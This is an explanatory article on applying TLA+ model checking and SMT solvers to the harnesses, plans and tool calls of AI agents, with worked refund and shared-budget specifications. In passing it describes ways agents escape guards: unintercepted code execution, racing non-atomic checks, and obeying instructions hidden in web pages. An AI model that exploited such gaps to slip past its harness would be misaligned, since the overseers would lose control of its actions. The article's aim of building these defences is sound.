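# Using state-machine specifications and model checking to limit what AI agents may do

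## State machines, model checking and AI agents

A state machine describes a system by the situations it can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. Model checking automatically searches those situations for one that breaks a stated rule. Engineers have used the two together for decades to find design errors in processors, network protocols and databases. In 2026, a number of them applied the method to AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by choosing software tools to run and reading the results. An agent that can issue refunds or change a production server can do irreversible harm, and a few hundred test conversations leave most of its possible behavior untested. A model checker covers every sequence of steps that a written design allows. Nobody can specify in advance what the language model will choose next, so most of this work leaves that choice completely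 open.

### A crossing with two lights

Brown University's *CS195Y Lecture 23* (2017) introduces the subject with two one-way roads that cross and a traffic light on each. Two variables describe the crossing, `ns` for the north–south light and `ew` for the east–west one, and each can be red, green or yellow. A *state* is the value of every variable at one moment. The crossing has nine conceivable states, such as RR (both lights red) and GR (north–south green, east–west red). It starts in RR.

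An *action* is a permitted kind of step from one state to the next. Its *guard* is the condition that must hold before the step may happen. Each light has three actions. It may go from green to yellow and from yellow to red whenever it shows the right colour, and it may go from red to green only if the other light is red. In TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language for state machines, the last of these looks as follows for the north–south light:

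```
GoNS ==  /\ ns = "red" /\ ew = "red"       \* the guard
         /\ ns' = "green" /\ ew' = ew      \* the effect
```

`/\` means "and", and a primed variable stands for the value after the step. A full specification consists of a formula for the starting states and one that joins all the actions with "or", usually with conditions about progress. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues (2002) note in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* that such a specification amounts to a state machine. The specification contains no schedule or probabilities. In RR, either light may turn green, and the specification does not determine which.

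A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states in one run, for instance RR, GR, YR, RR, RG. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. The Brown lecture starts with the invariant "both lights are not green at the same time" and then strengthens it to require that at least one light is always red. Both conditions hold with the guards above, because the crossing can reach only RR, GR, YR, RG and RY.

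Invariants belong to a wider class, the *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens. A finite trace is enough to show that a system violates a safety property, but a single state may not be. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the example of the German rule that every red phase of a traffic light follows a yellow one, which can only be checked by knowing the phase before the red. Rules for agents often depend on earlier events in the same way. *Soteria* (2026), a system for verifying agents' plans, gives the example that an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that same reservation. The usual solution is to add a variable that stores the relevant history, which turns the rule into an invariant.

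A *liveness property* states that something required eventually happens, for example that each light turns green. No finite trace can refute this, because the light might still change later. Liveness matters because a system that does nothing can satisfy every safety property. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of its example in which a typo stops anything from happening, and the safety check still passes.

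Even the correct crossing fails the liveness test, because the north–south light can cycle through RR, GR, YR and back to RR forever while the east–west traffic waits. Designers exclude such runs by adding a fairness assumption. Under weak fairness, an action whose guard *stays* true must eventually happen. This doesn't exclude the run above, because the east–west guard becomes false every time the north–south light turns green. Strong fairness does exclude it, because it also covers actions whose guards become true again and again.

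Each of these properties describes a single run, and every run must satisfy it. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that one therefore cannot directly state that a good outcome is *possible*, such as that a game is winnable, or compare two runs, which many security properties require.

### How a checker searches

TLC is the main model checker for TLA+. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes its two data structures: a set of all states seen so far and a queue of states whose successors it has not yet computed. TLC takes the state at the front of the queue and computes its successors, which are the states that a single action can lead to. It drops those it has seen before, tests the invariant on the rest, and puts them at the back of the queue. When the queue is empty, the search has covered every reachable state. If a state has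 no successors, TLC reports a deadlock.

For the crossing, this takes a few lines on paper. RR leads to GR and RG, which lead to YR and RY respectively, and both of those lead only back to RR. None of these five states is a violation.

Suppose the designer had instead written a guard that lets a light turn green whenever the other is *not green*. The search again goes from RR to GR and RG, then to YR and RY. But from YR the east–west light may now turn green, because north–south is only yellow. The crossing is then in YG, where one driver can be hurrying through on yellow while another pulls out. With the invariant "at least one light is red", TLC stops and prints RR, GR, YR, YG. With the weaker invariant "never both green", it visits eight of the nine states and reports no error. Both results are correct, because the weaker invariant doesn't rule out YG.

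The printed trace, or *counterexample*, is worth as much to a designer as the verdict. TLA+ documentation compares this breadth-first search to a ripple spreading in a pond: it reaches all states one step away before any state two steps away, so the first path it finds to a bad state is also a shortest one, with no irrelevant detours to read through. (Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC runs on a single thread.)

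The search finishes only if the number of reachable states is finite, and in many designs it is infinite because a queue of messages can grow without limit. The user therefore picks a small instance, such as the one in Yu and colleagues' example, which has three processors and queues of at most three messages. The number of states grows quickly with the size of the instance. In the leader election that Mészáros and colleagues use for teaching, three computers give 38 states and nine give more than a million. If TLC finds no errors, it has checked every reachable state of the chosen instance, but larger instances may still contain errors.

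Designers of concurrent and distributed systems accept this because their worst errors depend on timing. Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a test run exercises one of them. A bug that needs one rare order may never appear in testing and then appear in production, where there are millions of runs a day. Lamport and colleagues report that when they checked the memory system of the Alpha 21364 processor, TLC's traces often showed corner cases that the designers had not considered. The team found five errors in the design or its implementation, one with TLC directly and four by feeding its traces to a hardware simulator as tests. Software companies, including Amazon, later adopted the same practice. Lamport and colleagues also describe an error in an earlier Alpha protocol that occurred only with four processors, two memory locations and more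 than 15 messages. The team believed that only a proof could have caught it, because an instance of that size had too many states to search.

### What an SMT solver does instead

Several of the methods for agents rely on another kind of tool, the *SMT solver*, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data. To check a rule, an engineer writes its negation and has the solver look for values that satisfy it. Any values it finds are a concrete violation of the rule. If it returns "unsat", no such values exist, and the rule holds for all inputs, even if there are infinitely many.

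A policy in a post by an Amazon engineer, Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, makes a convenient exercise. It lets a refund agent call the refund tool when the amount is below 500. Elsewhere in the post Brooker mentions a stricter rule, that a refund may not exceed the purchase price. Does the first guarantee the second? The formula to solve is

amount < 500 and amount > price,

and a solver would return something like a refund of 300 on a purchase of 40. Add the condition amount ≤ price to the policy and the formula contradicts itself, so the result is "unsat". TLC could only have tried a finite list of amounts. On the other hand, Brooker's stricter rule also allows only one refund per order, and no formula about a single call's amount and price can capture that. It needs a record of what has already happened, which is to say a state.

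The two techniques can also be combined. Apalache, the checker that *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* introduced in 2019, translates the steps of a TLA+ specification into SMT constraints, and it outperformed TLC on examples with large state spaces. It is less predictable, however, because solvers can time out or return "unknown". *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes "performance cliffs", where a small edit turns a check of under a second into one that never finishes. The same essay argues that explicit enumeration has been technically obsolete since the mid-1990s and survives because any software engineer can understand it.

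Both kinds of checker have bugs. In *Who checks the model checkers?*, Konnov (2026) generated about 20 million TLA+ specifications, mainly to compare the verdicts of TLC and Apalache. He found 4 defects that produced wrong verdicts in TLC and 17 in Apalache. Some were triggered only by formulas that nobody would write by hand, but this is less reassuring now that programs write many of the formulas.

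### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs ordinary software around it to act. Engineers call this software the *harness*. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the two interact. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

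The model proposes actions, and something else executes them. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". *GURU* (2026) observes, however, that in many deployments the same model, or a second one, also judges the work, so the decision again rests with a component whose output nobody can guarantee.

The vocabulary of the traffic lights carries over directly. Take a refund agent whose harness records, for each order, the price, whether the agent has looked the order up, and whether it has paid a refund. Looking up an order has no guard. A refund has three conditions: the agent has looked up the order, it has not refunded it yet, and the amount is no higher than the price. The *permitted action set* in a state *s* is then the set of actions whose guards hold in *s*:

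Permitted(*s*) = { *a* : the guard of *a* is true in *s* }.

At the start, the set of allowed calls contains lookups and the final answer. Once the agent has looked up an order for 40 dollars, the set also contains every refund on that order up to 40 dollars. After the agent has paid one of these refunds, the set no longer contains any refunds on that order. The harness only has to evaluate the guard on the call the agent proposes, so it never has to list the whole set, which may be enormous.

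### The model as an unrestricted chooser

What should the specification assume about the model? It would be natural to describe how a well-trained model behaves, but nobody has a description of that which would support a proof. So specifiers assume nothing. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle" and represents only the calls it can emit. In TLA+ the whole arrangement fits in a few lines:

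```
Propose ==  /\ pending = None
            /\ pending' \in Calls          \* any call at all
            /\ UNCHANGED record
Execute ==  /\ pending # None /\ Guard(pending, record)
            /\ record' \in Outcomes(pending, record)
            /\ pending' = None
Refuse  ==  /\ pending # None /\ ~Guard(pending, record)
            /\ pending' = None /\ UNCHANGED record
```

`Propose` represents the language model and allows the next call to be any of the possible calls. `Execute` and `Refuse` belong to the harness. The tool can return any result that `Outcomes` allows. A checker exploring this specification tries every call in every reachable state, in every order.

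Distributed-systems engineers have long treated networks this way. They design protocols that work whichever messages are lost, so they don't need to predict the losses. With agents, an invariant that holds for every possible sequence of proposals also holds for whatever sequence a particular model produces, because the checker has already covered that sequence. This is true even if the model has misread its task, is following instructions an attacker hid in a web page, or is replaced next year.

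The search can also be small enough for a machine to enumerate every sequence of calls. Metere reduces each call to the capability it requires, such as reading a file or reaching the network, and represents all undeclared capabilities with one symbol. Ten declared capabilities therefore give eleven symbols, and runs of eight calls give 11⁸ possible sequences, or about 214 million.

All of this assumes that the harness intercepts every call before it takes effect. Brooker ensures this with conventional network controls that let the agent's environment send packets only to a single gateway, which applies the policy. Without controls of this kind, an agent that can write and run its own code can bypass the guards.

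One objection is that the assumption is too pessimistic. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* (2026) accepts the approach but warns that a checker may return attack paths that no real model would follow, and that telling these apart from design flaws is hard in practice. Sorting them does take engineers' time, but the objection is a weaker reason to discount the paths than it seems, because the claim that no real model would follow them must also hold for models under attack. Engineers at Microsoft drew the opposite lesson from four incidents with agents: "If the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it".

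The more serious limit is that no harness can guarantee liveness, meaning that the agent eventually finishes its task. A model whose choices are unrestricted may propose the same useless lookup forever, or propose nothing. Proving that the agent finishes would require a fairness assumption about the model, which the harness cannot enforce. Metere identifies the model's freedom to refuse to act as the one thing his three verification methods do not cover. Brooker similarly says that prompting and training do a lot to raise the success rate, but that safety has to come from a deterministic layer outside the agent.

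### Three things to check

The first candidate is the harness's *design*, which is the closest to what TLA+ users have always done. A harness is concurrent software. Tool calls run in parallel and finish out of order, connections drop mid-reply, and users press Stop while a command is running. Joshi writes the requirements this creates as invariants, for example that every call the user saw start ends exactly once, and that no new tool starts after a stop. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist based on these invariants to a harness Joshi had built, 11 items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a larger exercise in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalize the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in the proof language Lean and sometimes in TLA+. This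 led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus add that the formalization is the model's interpretation of the code, so proving something about it does not yet prove it about the program.

A checker can also examine a *plan* and reject it before the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools. A plan is much smaller than a design because it is a single intended path, while a design allows millions. *Soteria* supports such checks by giving each tool a contract, with one condition on its inputs and another that relates inputs to outputs. However, the agent commits to the plan before it has seen the results. If a lookup returns an unexpected price, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense, so *Soteria* also enforces its rules while the agent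 runs.

The remaining object is *each call as the model makes it*. The harness, or a monitor attached to it, has access to the call's actual arguments and everything that has happened so far. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) calls for something independent of the agent to evaluate each call before execution. *MENTOR* (2026) checks the order of calls with temporal logic and their arguments with SMT constraints. When it blocks a call, it returns advice to the model on what to do first or how to repair the call. Such a check requires no prediction, but it covers only one step, and a step that every guard allows can still lead to a bad state if the guards are wrong. In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences of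 steps.

Checks on the design and checks on each call are therefore both needed, and ordinary mathematical induction connects them. If the invariant holds at the start, and every action whose guard is true preserves it, then it always holds, whatever the model proposes. Checking the design shows that these actions preserve the invariant, either for the instance searched or, with a proof, in general. Checking each call ensures that the running system takes no other steps. The argument no longer applies if the guard in the harness differs from the guard in the specification, even by as little as the difference between "not green" and "red".

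## Writing a specification of permitted actions and checking it

Someone first has to write down those guards and everything they refer to. They must choose which tools and stored data to include, which variables to keep, when each action may happen, what the agent's surroundings may do, and which properties to check. A refund agent for a very small shop shows how each choice affects the result. The shop has two customers, A and B. A owns order o1 and B owns order o2. The agent pays refunds at the request of whoever is logged in, and the rule is that only an order's owner may get it refunded.

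### From the boundary to the guards

The first step is to decide which tools the specification covers, since an agent may have dozens and most are irrelevant to any one rule. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents comply with a written policy, represents a policy by the relevant tools and variables, and one relation per tool that links the state before a call, the call's arguments and the state after it. The ownership rule needs only the refund tool. The specification can leave out search and email, provided that they can neither pay out money nor change who owns an order. A tool that runs arbitrary database queries could interfere with nearly every rule, so either the specification has to cover it or the agent has to do without it.

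*LEANGUARD* (2026) offers a useful checklist for choosing variables. It lists what a program can depend on when deciding whether to allow an agent's call: the stored data, the agent's earlier actions, what the user has already seen, any prior authorization, and whether the agent has already attempted the operation. The ownership rule uses only two variables, `user` for who is logged in and `refundedBy` for who obtained the refund of each order. The owner of each order is a constant, because ownership never changes in this shop.

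The guard on a refund requires that somebody is logged in and that nobody has refunded the order yet. It should also require that the logged-in person owns the order, but the first version below deliberately omits this condition. Customers log in and out themselves, and the specification lets them do so between any two of the agent's calls.

```
Users  == {"A", "B"}
Orders == {"o1", "o2"}
Owner  == [o1 |-> "A", o2 |-> "B"]       \* A owns o1, B owns o2
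None   == "none"

VARIABLES user,                          \* who is logged in
          refundedBy                     \* who got each order refunded

Init ==      /\ user = None              \* at first nobody is logged in
             /\ refundedBy = [o \in Orders |-> None]   \* no refunds yet

Login(u) ==  /\ user = None              \* guard: the session is free
             /\ user' = u                \* effect: u is now logged in
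             /\ UNCHANGED refundedBy     \* refunds stay as they were

Logout ==    /\ user # None              \* guard: somebody is logged in
             /\ user' = None             \* effect: the session is free
             /\ UNCHANGED refundedBy

Refund(o) == /\ user # None              \* guard: somebody is logged in
             /\ refundedBy[o] = None     \* guard: no refund of o so far
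             /\ refundedBy' = [refundedBy EXCEPT ![o] = user]
             /\ UNCHANGED user           \* the session stays as it was

Next ==      \/ \E u \in Users : Login(u)     \* some user logs in, or
             \/ Logout                        \* the user logs out, or
             \/ \E o \in Orders : Refund(o)   \* the agent refunds an order

OnlyOwner == \A o \in Orders : refundedBy[o] \in {None, Owner[o]}
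```

`==` introduces a definition and `#` means "not equal to". `refundedBy` is a table with one entry per order, and the `EXCEPT` line describes the same table with the entry for *o* changed to the current user. `\E` means "for some" and `\A` means "for all", so the last line, the invariant, requires every entry to be empty or the owner's name.

### Running the checker

`user` can take three values and so can each of the two entries in `refundedBy`, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conceivable states. This version can reach all of them, and 15 break the rule. TLC finds a violation after two steps, then prints the trace and stops. In that trace, Login(A) puts A in the session and Refund(o2) records a refund of B's order under A's name.

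The repair is one more line in the guard of `Refund`:

```
             /\ user = Owner[o]          \* guard: the user owns the order
```

The entry for o1 can now only be empty or A, and the entry for o2 only empty or B. That leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 reachable states, the same 12 that obeyed the rule before.

This check cannot detect repeated refunds to the same person. If the line `refundedBy[o] = None` is deleted from the repaired version, the agent can refund o1 to A repeatedly, but TLC still finds 12 states and no error. A model checker can only find errors that show up in the specification's variables, and these record who got a refund but not how much money left the shop. A second refund to A replaces A with A, so the state doesn't change. Detecting double payment requires another variable, such as a count of payments per order, and a rule that the count never exceeds one.

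### What the surroundings may do

The 12 states also depend on assumptions about everything other than the agent, namely that orders keep their owners, payments never fail halfway, and no employee issues refunds by hand. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), whose system checks calls against rules about their order and about stored data, similarly assumes that no other process modifies the tools' data. That may be true of one agent with its own database. Otherwise, the specification needs a separate action for anything else that can change the data.

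Suppose customers can give orders away. `Owner` becomes a variable, and a new action, Transfer, hands an order to the other customer. TLC now reports a violation in which A logs in, A gets o1 refunded, and o1 then passes to B. The agent has done nothing wrong, because A owned the order at the time of the refund. The fault lies in the invariant, which compares an old refund with the present owner. *Auxiliary Variables*, a chapter of the online course Learn TLA+, describes a similar case in which a database changes during a client's request. The remedy is to save the old value in an extra variable at the moment it matters. Here `Refund` would also record the order's current owner, and the invariant would use that record. The false alarm is still useful because it makes the writer decide what the rule means.

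A specification needs to limit how many failures can occur. If a payment service may fail every time, there is always a possible run in which nobody gets paid. Learn TLA+ suggests a variable that holds the number of failures remaining and decreases by one with each failure, so that the writer can check the design with no failures, then with one.

The agent's own decisions also belong here, since the specification leaves them open. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model design protocols for teams of agents and used TLC to look for flaws in them. Each decision point, such as approving a draft or requesting revisions, is an explicit "either/or", and TLC tries both branches with every possible timing of the other agents. Of 48 protocols, 30 passed at the first attempt, and the others needed up to four rounds of repair. In one task, where seven agents write a survey paper,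 TLC found that the coordinating agent could finish before another had completed its revisions, leaving three more agents stuck.

### Why the states multiply, and what helps

In the repaired shop, every additional order doubles the number of states, because the order is either refunded or not. With *n* orders there are 3 × 2ⁿ states: 3,072 for ten orders, 3,145,728 for twenty, and over three billion for thirty. Engineers call this *state explosion*. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), gives the general result that *n* processes with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ states together.

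The state spaces of concurrent programs can grow even faster. *State Space Explosion* (Kuppe, 2018) reports that a lock from the Linux kernel has 7 states with one process, about 10,000 with two, 36 million with three and over 12 billion with four. The four-process run took days on a 32-core machine. State spaces for teams of agents can be more manageable. One of the 48 protocols that Xia and colleagues checked grows from 525 states with three agents to 2.1 million with seven, and TLC finished checking each protocol in under a minute.

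Using a computer with more cores helps only a little. According to *TLA+ Tools*, Lamport's page about the software, TLC's speed increases roughly in proportion to the number of cores, up to 32 cores and beyond. But each additional order doubles the work, so a checker that runs 32 times as fast can handle only five more orders in the same time (2⁵ = 32).

The usual first remedy is to check a smaller instance. Learn TLA+'s *Optimizing Model Checking* gives an example in which three workers and seven numbers produce 28 million states, and removing one worker leaves 1.3 million. It also argues that most bugs show up in small instances. A violation of the ownership rule needs only one customer and one order that belongs to somebody else, so adding more orders creates no new way to break the rule. This reasoning is specific to the ownership rule, and each new rule needs its own argument for why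 a small instance is enough.

Xia and colleagues cap the length of the message queues between agents and state the cap as an invariant. The model checker therefore reports a run that would exceed the cap as an error instead of silently dropping it from the search.

A second remedy, which Learn TLA+ calls the most important, is to leave out detail. Beginners record a server's load as a number from 0 to 100, while experienced writers use 0 to 3, or just "overloaded" or "not overloaded". The refund agent's specification above leaves out prices, dates and product names. Leaving out detail is legitimate if every step of the detailed system has a counterpart in the simplified one. A theorem that Clarke and colleagues cite shows that a rule that holds in all runs of the simplified system then also holds in the detailed one.

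A specification can safely leave out a *guard*, such as a 30-day limit on refunds, because the simplified agent can then do everything the real one can and more, so the worst outcome is a false alarm. Leaving out an *action*, such as Transfer, is dangerous because the real system will take steps that the model checker never explored.

Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in names. If A and B own ten orders each, it matters only how many of each one's orders the agent has refunded, not which ones. The shop with twenty orders then has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 states instead of 3,145,728. TLC merges such states when the writer declares a set of values to be interchangeable. With three interchangeable workers, the example in Learn TLA+ shrinks from 28 million states to 4.7 million, close to the expected factor of 3! = 6.

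TLC doesn't check whether a symmetry declaration is correct, as TLA+ Toolbox's *Model Values and Symmetry* warns, and a wrong one can hide errors. In the shop with two orders, o1 and o2 have different owners, so they aren't interchangeable. If the writer declares that they are, TLC treats "A got o1 refunded" and "A got o2 refunded" as the same state, and tests the rule only on whichever it reaches first. In a model this small, TLC would still find the missing guard by another path, but in a larger one it might not. TLA+ Toolbox also advises against using symmetry when checking liveness properties, because TLC can then report errors that don't exist.

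Symbolic checking avoids listing the states at all. Apalache writes out a fixed number of steps as one formula for its SMT solver. For two steps of the refund agent, with *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ as the successive states, it is

Init(*s*₀) ∧ Next(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ Next(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ (¬OnlyOwner(*s*₀) ∨ ¬OnlyOwner(*s*₁) ∨ ¬OnlyOwner(*s*₂)).

Without the ownership guard, the solver finds a solution in which A is logged in at *s*₁ and A's name is recorded against o2 at *s*₂. The formula for one step has no solution. The formula's size depends on the number of steps, and much less on the number of states. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, which could in principle be in 2⁹⁵¹⁰ states. A simpler kind of solver found the circuit's shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

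### What a passing check leaves open

TLC checks runs of every length within its small instance, while Apalache by default checks only runs of up to ten steps. In the shop with twenty orders, the state in which the agent has refunded everything and nobody is logged in takes 24 steps to reach (two logins, twenty refunds and two logouts), so a ten-step search misses it. A 24-step search would be complete because no reachable state of this shop is further from the start, but Clarke and colleagues note that such distances are hard to compute for real designs.

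Induction removes the limit on the length of the runs that can be checked. Apalache's *Running the Tool* describes how to look for an *inductive invariant*, which is a condition that passes three tests. First, every starting state satisfies it. Second, every possible step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that does, even if the system can't reach the first state. Third, it implies the rule one cares about. Each test involves at most one step.

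`OnlyOwner` passes all three as it stands. Only `Refund` changes the table, and its guard ensures that the name it writes is the owner's. A reader can see that this holds for any number of customers and orders, but Apalache needs finite data, so a machine-checked result for every size requires a proof. TLA+ users write such proofs for a proof checker called TLAPS. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents TLC and Apalache alongside TLAPS, so that they can test a proposed invariant on a small instance and use any counterexample to improve it before they attempt the proof.

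### Two agents and one budget

A guard on each call would have been enough for everything so far, but it fails in the next case. Two agents share a refund budget of 100, and each tries to pay out 60. Before paying, each agent's harness checks that the total would stay within the budget. `step` records how far each agent has got, and `spent` is the total paid out, initially 0.

```
Check(a) == /\ step[a] = "start"
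            /\ spent + 60 <= 100         \* guard: enough money is left
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] = "cleared"]
            /\ UNCHANGED spent           \* no money has moved yet

Pay(a) ==   /\ step[a] = "cleared"       \* guard: a has passed its check
            /\ spent' = spent + 60       \* effect: the money leaves
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] = "paid"]

WithinBudget == spent <= 100
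```

If one agent checks and pays before the other checks, the second agent finds only 40 left and stops. But both may check while `spent` is still 0. Then both pay, and the total comes to 120. There are six orders in which two agents can each try to check and then pay, and four of them overspend. TLC finds the problem within nine states. (The user has to switch off its deadlock warning, because here an agent with nothing left to do is a normal ending.)

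*Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) reproduced the same error with one item in stock and two buyers. Both buyers read a stock of 1 and subtract one, which leaves the stock at −1. Eisele had also tested the arithmetic of a single reservation on a thousand stock levels, but that test could not have exposed the error because each reservation is correct by itself.

The error also occurs in production. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and 11 entries in its catalog involve a race between sub-agents drawing on one budget. In an experiment that recreated the race, the unprotected version overspent in all 30 runs, so the bad order need not be rare. Three protected versions, including an ordinary counter with a proper lock, never overspent.

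In TLA+, an action's guard and effect belong to a single indivisible step. The induction that connects checks on the design with checks on each call relies on this. A harness that evaluates a guard, waits, and then acts is performing two actions, and the guard may become false between them. If the specification had treated checking and paying as one action, TLC would have found no error and the real agents would still have overspent. Merging steps can greatly reduce the number of states, from 28 million to 2.4 million in the Learn TLA+ example, but Learn TLA+ warns that steps that are too coarse can hide real errors.

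One repair is to make the software match the merged action, with a lock or a database command that tests and subtracts in one go. If the payment itself is slow, however, a lock makes every other agent wait for it. The alternative is to set the money aside at the moment of the check, using a new variable `reserved` that starts at 0:

```
Reserve(a) == /\ step[a] = "start"
              /\ reserved + 60 <= 100    \* guard: enough is unreserved
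              /\ reserved' = reserved + 60
              /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] = "cleared"]
              /\ UNCHANGED spent
```

`Pay` stays the same, except that it leaves `reserved` unchanged. Now five states are reachable and none exceeds the budget. `Reserve` must still be indivisible in the running software, but it only updates one number, which is quick.

Reservations also have drawbacks. If an agent crashes after reserving 60, that amount stays tied up until something releases it. When nobody knows the price in advance, the agent has to reserve enough for a bad case. Khan's default method for calls to language models reserves four to six times what the calls end up costing.

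The shared budget also shows how a model with too few agents can miss an error. If each agent in the faulty version pays 50 instead of 60, two agents spend at most 100 and TLC reports no error, but three agents can spend 150. With payments of 10, the error appears only once there are eleven agents. It is better to shrink the budget as well, so that it has room for only one payment. Two agents are then enough to reveal the error.

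`WithinBudget` is true in every reachable state of the repaired version, but it is not an inductive invariant because it fails the one-step test. If the agents have spent 60, nothing is reserved, and an agent has clearance to pay another 60, the state satisfies `WithinBudget` but the next payment breaks it. The system can never reach that state, but `WithinBudget` doesn't rule it out. The writer has to add that `reserved` is at most 100 and equals 60 times the number of agents that have clearance or have paid, and that `spent` equals 60 times the number that have paid. It follows that `spent` never exceeds `reserved`, and the longer condition passes the one-step test for any number of agents.

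### Which rules a checker can test

Wayne, who has taught TLA+ for years, wrote his September 2026 post against the idea that formal methods would solve agentic software development once and for all. A checker needs a property to check, and TLA+ can express only some of them. Invariants such as `OnlyOwner` and `WithinBudget` are the simplest kind. *Step properties* compare a state with the next one. For example, a session should never pass directly from one customer to another:

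```
[][user # None => user' \in {user, None}]_user
```

`[]` means "always", and the `_user` at the end exempts steps that don't change `user`. No invariant on `user` could express this, because either A or B may be logged in. A step property would also have worked for the orders that change owners. It can require each refund to have the current owner's name on it when it first appears, which makes a record of past owners unnecessary.

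Liveness properties can require that every agent with clearance eventually pays. They need a fairness assumption, which is reasonable for `Pay` because ordinary code in the harness carries it out. Xia and colleagues check only safety properties, so a protocol can pass their check and still let two agents exchange messages forever. Liveness properties are simpler for the finite plans that Dantas and colleagues consider, because "eventually" means "before the plan ends". A checker can therefore reject a plan that leaves a customer logged in.

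Rules that depend on steps further back, such as Wayne's example that a computer must turn on within ten steps of someone pressing the power button, need an added *history variable* to record what happened. For example, a limit of three refunds per session needs a refund counter that `Login` resets. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* gives rules for adding such variables without changing the behaviors the specification describes.

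Learn TLA+ adds the rule of thumb that no guard should depend on a history variable, and that if one does, the real system has to store that information as well. The guard uses `refundedBy` only to check whether someone has had the order refunded, so the real system has to store that fact. Only the rule depends on who it was. Extra variables also increase the number of states. Recording which process moved last raised the count in the course's example from 28 million to 80 million.

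Checking that an action is possible is harder, and it matters a great deal for agents. If a misplaced condition makes the guard of `Refund` always false, three states remain and `OnlyOwner` still passes, so the writer also needs to check that B *can* get o2 refunded. TLA+ cannot state this property, but the writer can declare the opposite, that B never gets o2 refunded, as an invariant. TLC then reports the counterexample Login(B), Refund(o2), which shows that the refund is possible. *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023), an earlier issue of Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, calls this a well-known idiom and notes that each such check needs a separate run of TLC.

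The trick doesn't work for a rule such as "from every state, the owner of an order without a refund can still get one". Clarke and colleagues give the example that a system can always be restarted. Some temporal logics can express this, but linear ones, including TLA+, cannot. The workaround in Computer Things is to export the whole state graph to graph-analysis software and search it there. The shop has only 12 states, so the rule can be checked by hand. It holds because whoever is logged in can log out, and the owner can then log in.

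Most rules about secrecy compare one run with another. Suppose the harness rejects an improper request with either "already refunded" or "not your order", and tests for the first before the second. A can then ask about B's order, o2, and learn whether B has had a refund. Neither answer is suspicious in itself, so the leak appears only when one compares a run in which B got a refund with one in which B didn't. Security researchers call such rules *hyperproperties*. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, check them by specifying two copies of the system. The rule then becomes an ordinary one about the pair: if A has made the same requests in both copies, A has received the same answers.

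For the repaired shop this means up to 12 × 12 = 144 combined states, even before the writer adds variables for requests and answers. Lamport and Schneider write that the method fits every published hyperproperty they found, except those that involve probability. However, secrecy can hold for a design but fail for a program that follows it. If the design allows either answer at any time, the answers reveal nothing. A program that always answers "already refunded" when that is true still follows the design, but its answers leak information about refunds.

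TLC cannot check statistical rules, because the specification contains no probabilities. For example, it cannot check whether the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of requests, or whether 95% of refunds arrive within a minute. TLA+ also describes behavior as a series of steps, with no built-in clock, so a 30-day limit needs a variable that counts days.

Nobody has a formula for some rules, such as refunding only customers with a good reason. Wayne notes that no formal method can help with these. The writer can still leave the judgment to a person, who sets a variable `approved`, and have TLC check that the agent never pays while `approved` is false.

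## What a specification costs and who can write it

The refund agent's specification fits on one page, and someone fluent in TLA+ could type it in a few minutes. Most of the work is learning the notation, finding out what the rules are, turning them into formulas, checking that the formulas mean what the business intended, and revisiting all of this when the policy or the software changes. Language models can now write formulas with little human effort, so the other tasks make up a larger share of the work.

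### Where the effort goes

Wayne promotes TLA+ in the newsletter Computer Things, but *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025) calls the language hard for programmers to learn. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), Wayne uses 80 hours of practice as a round figure for learning to apply formal methods, and wonders whether language models cut this to 20 hours or only to 75. These figures are illustrations and were not measured.

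Finding the rules takes more knowledge of the business than of logic. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe an Amazon service that turns policy documents into formulas. When they tried it on Ryanair's refund policy, they found that it didn't settle what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. An engineer who notices such a gap still needs someone with authority over refunds to decide what the rule should be.

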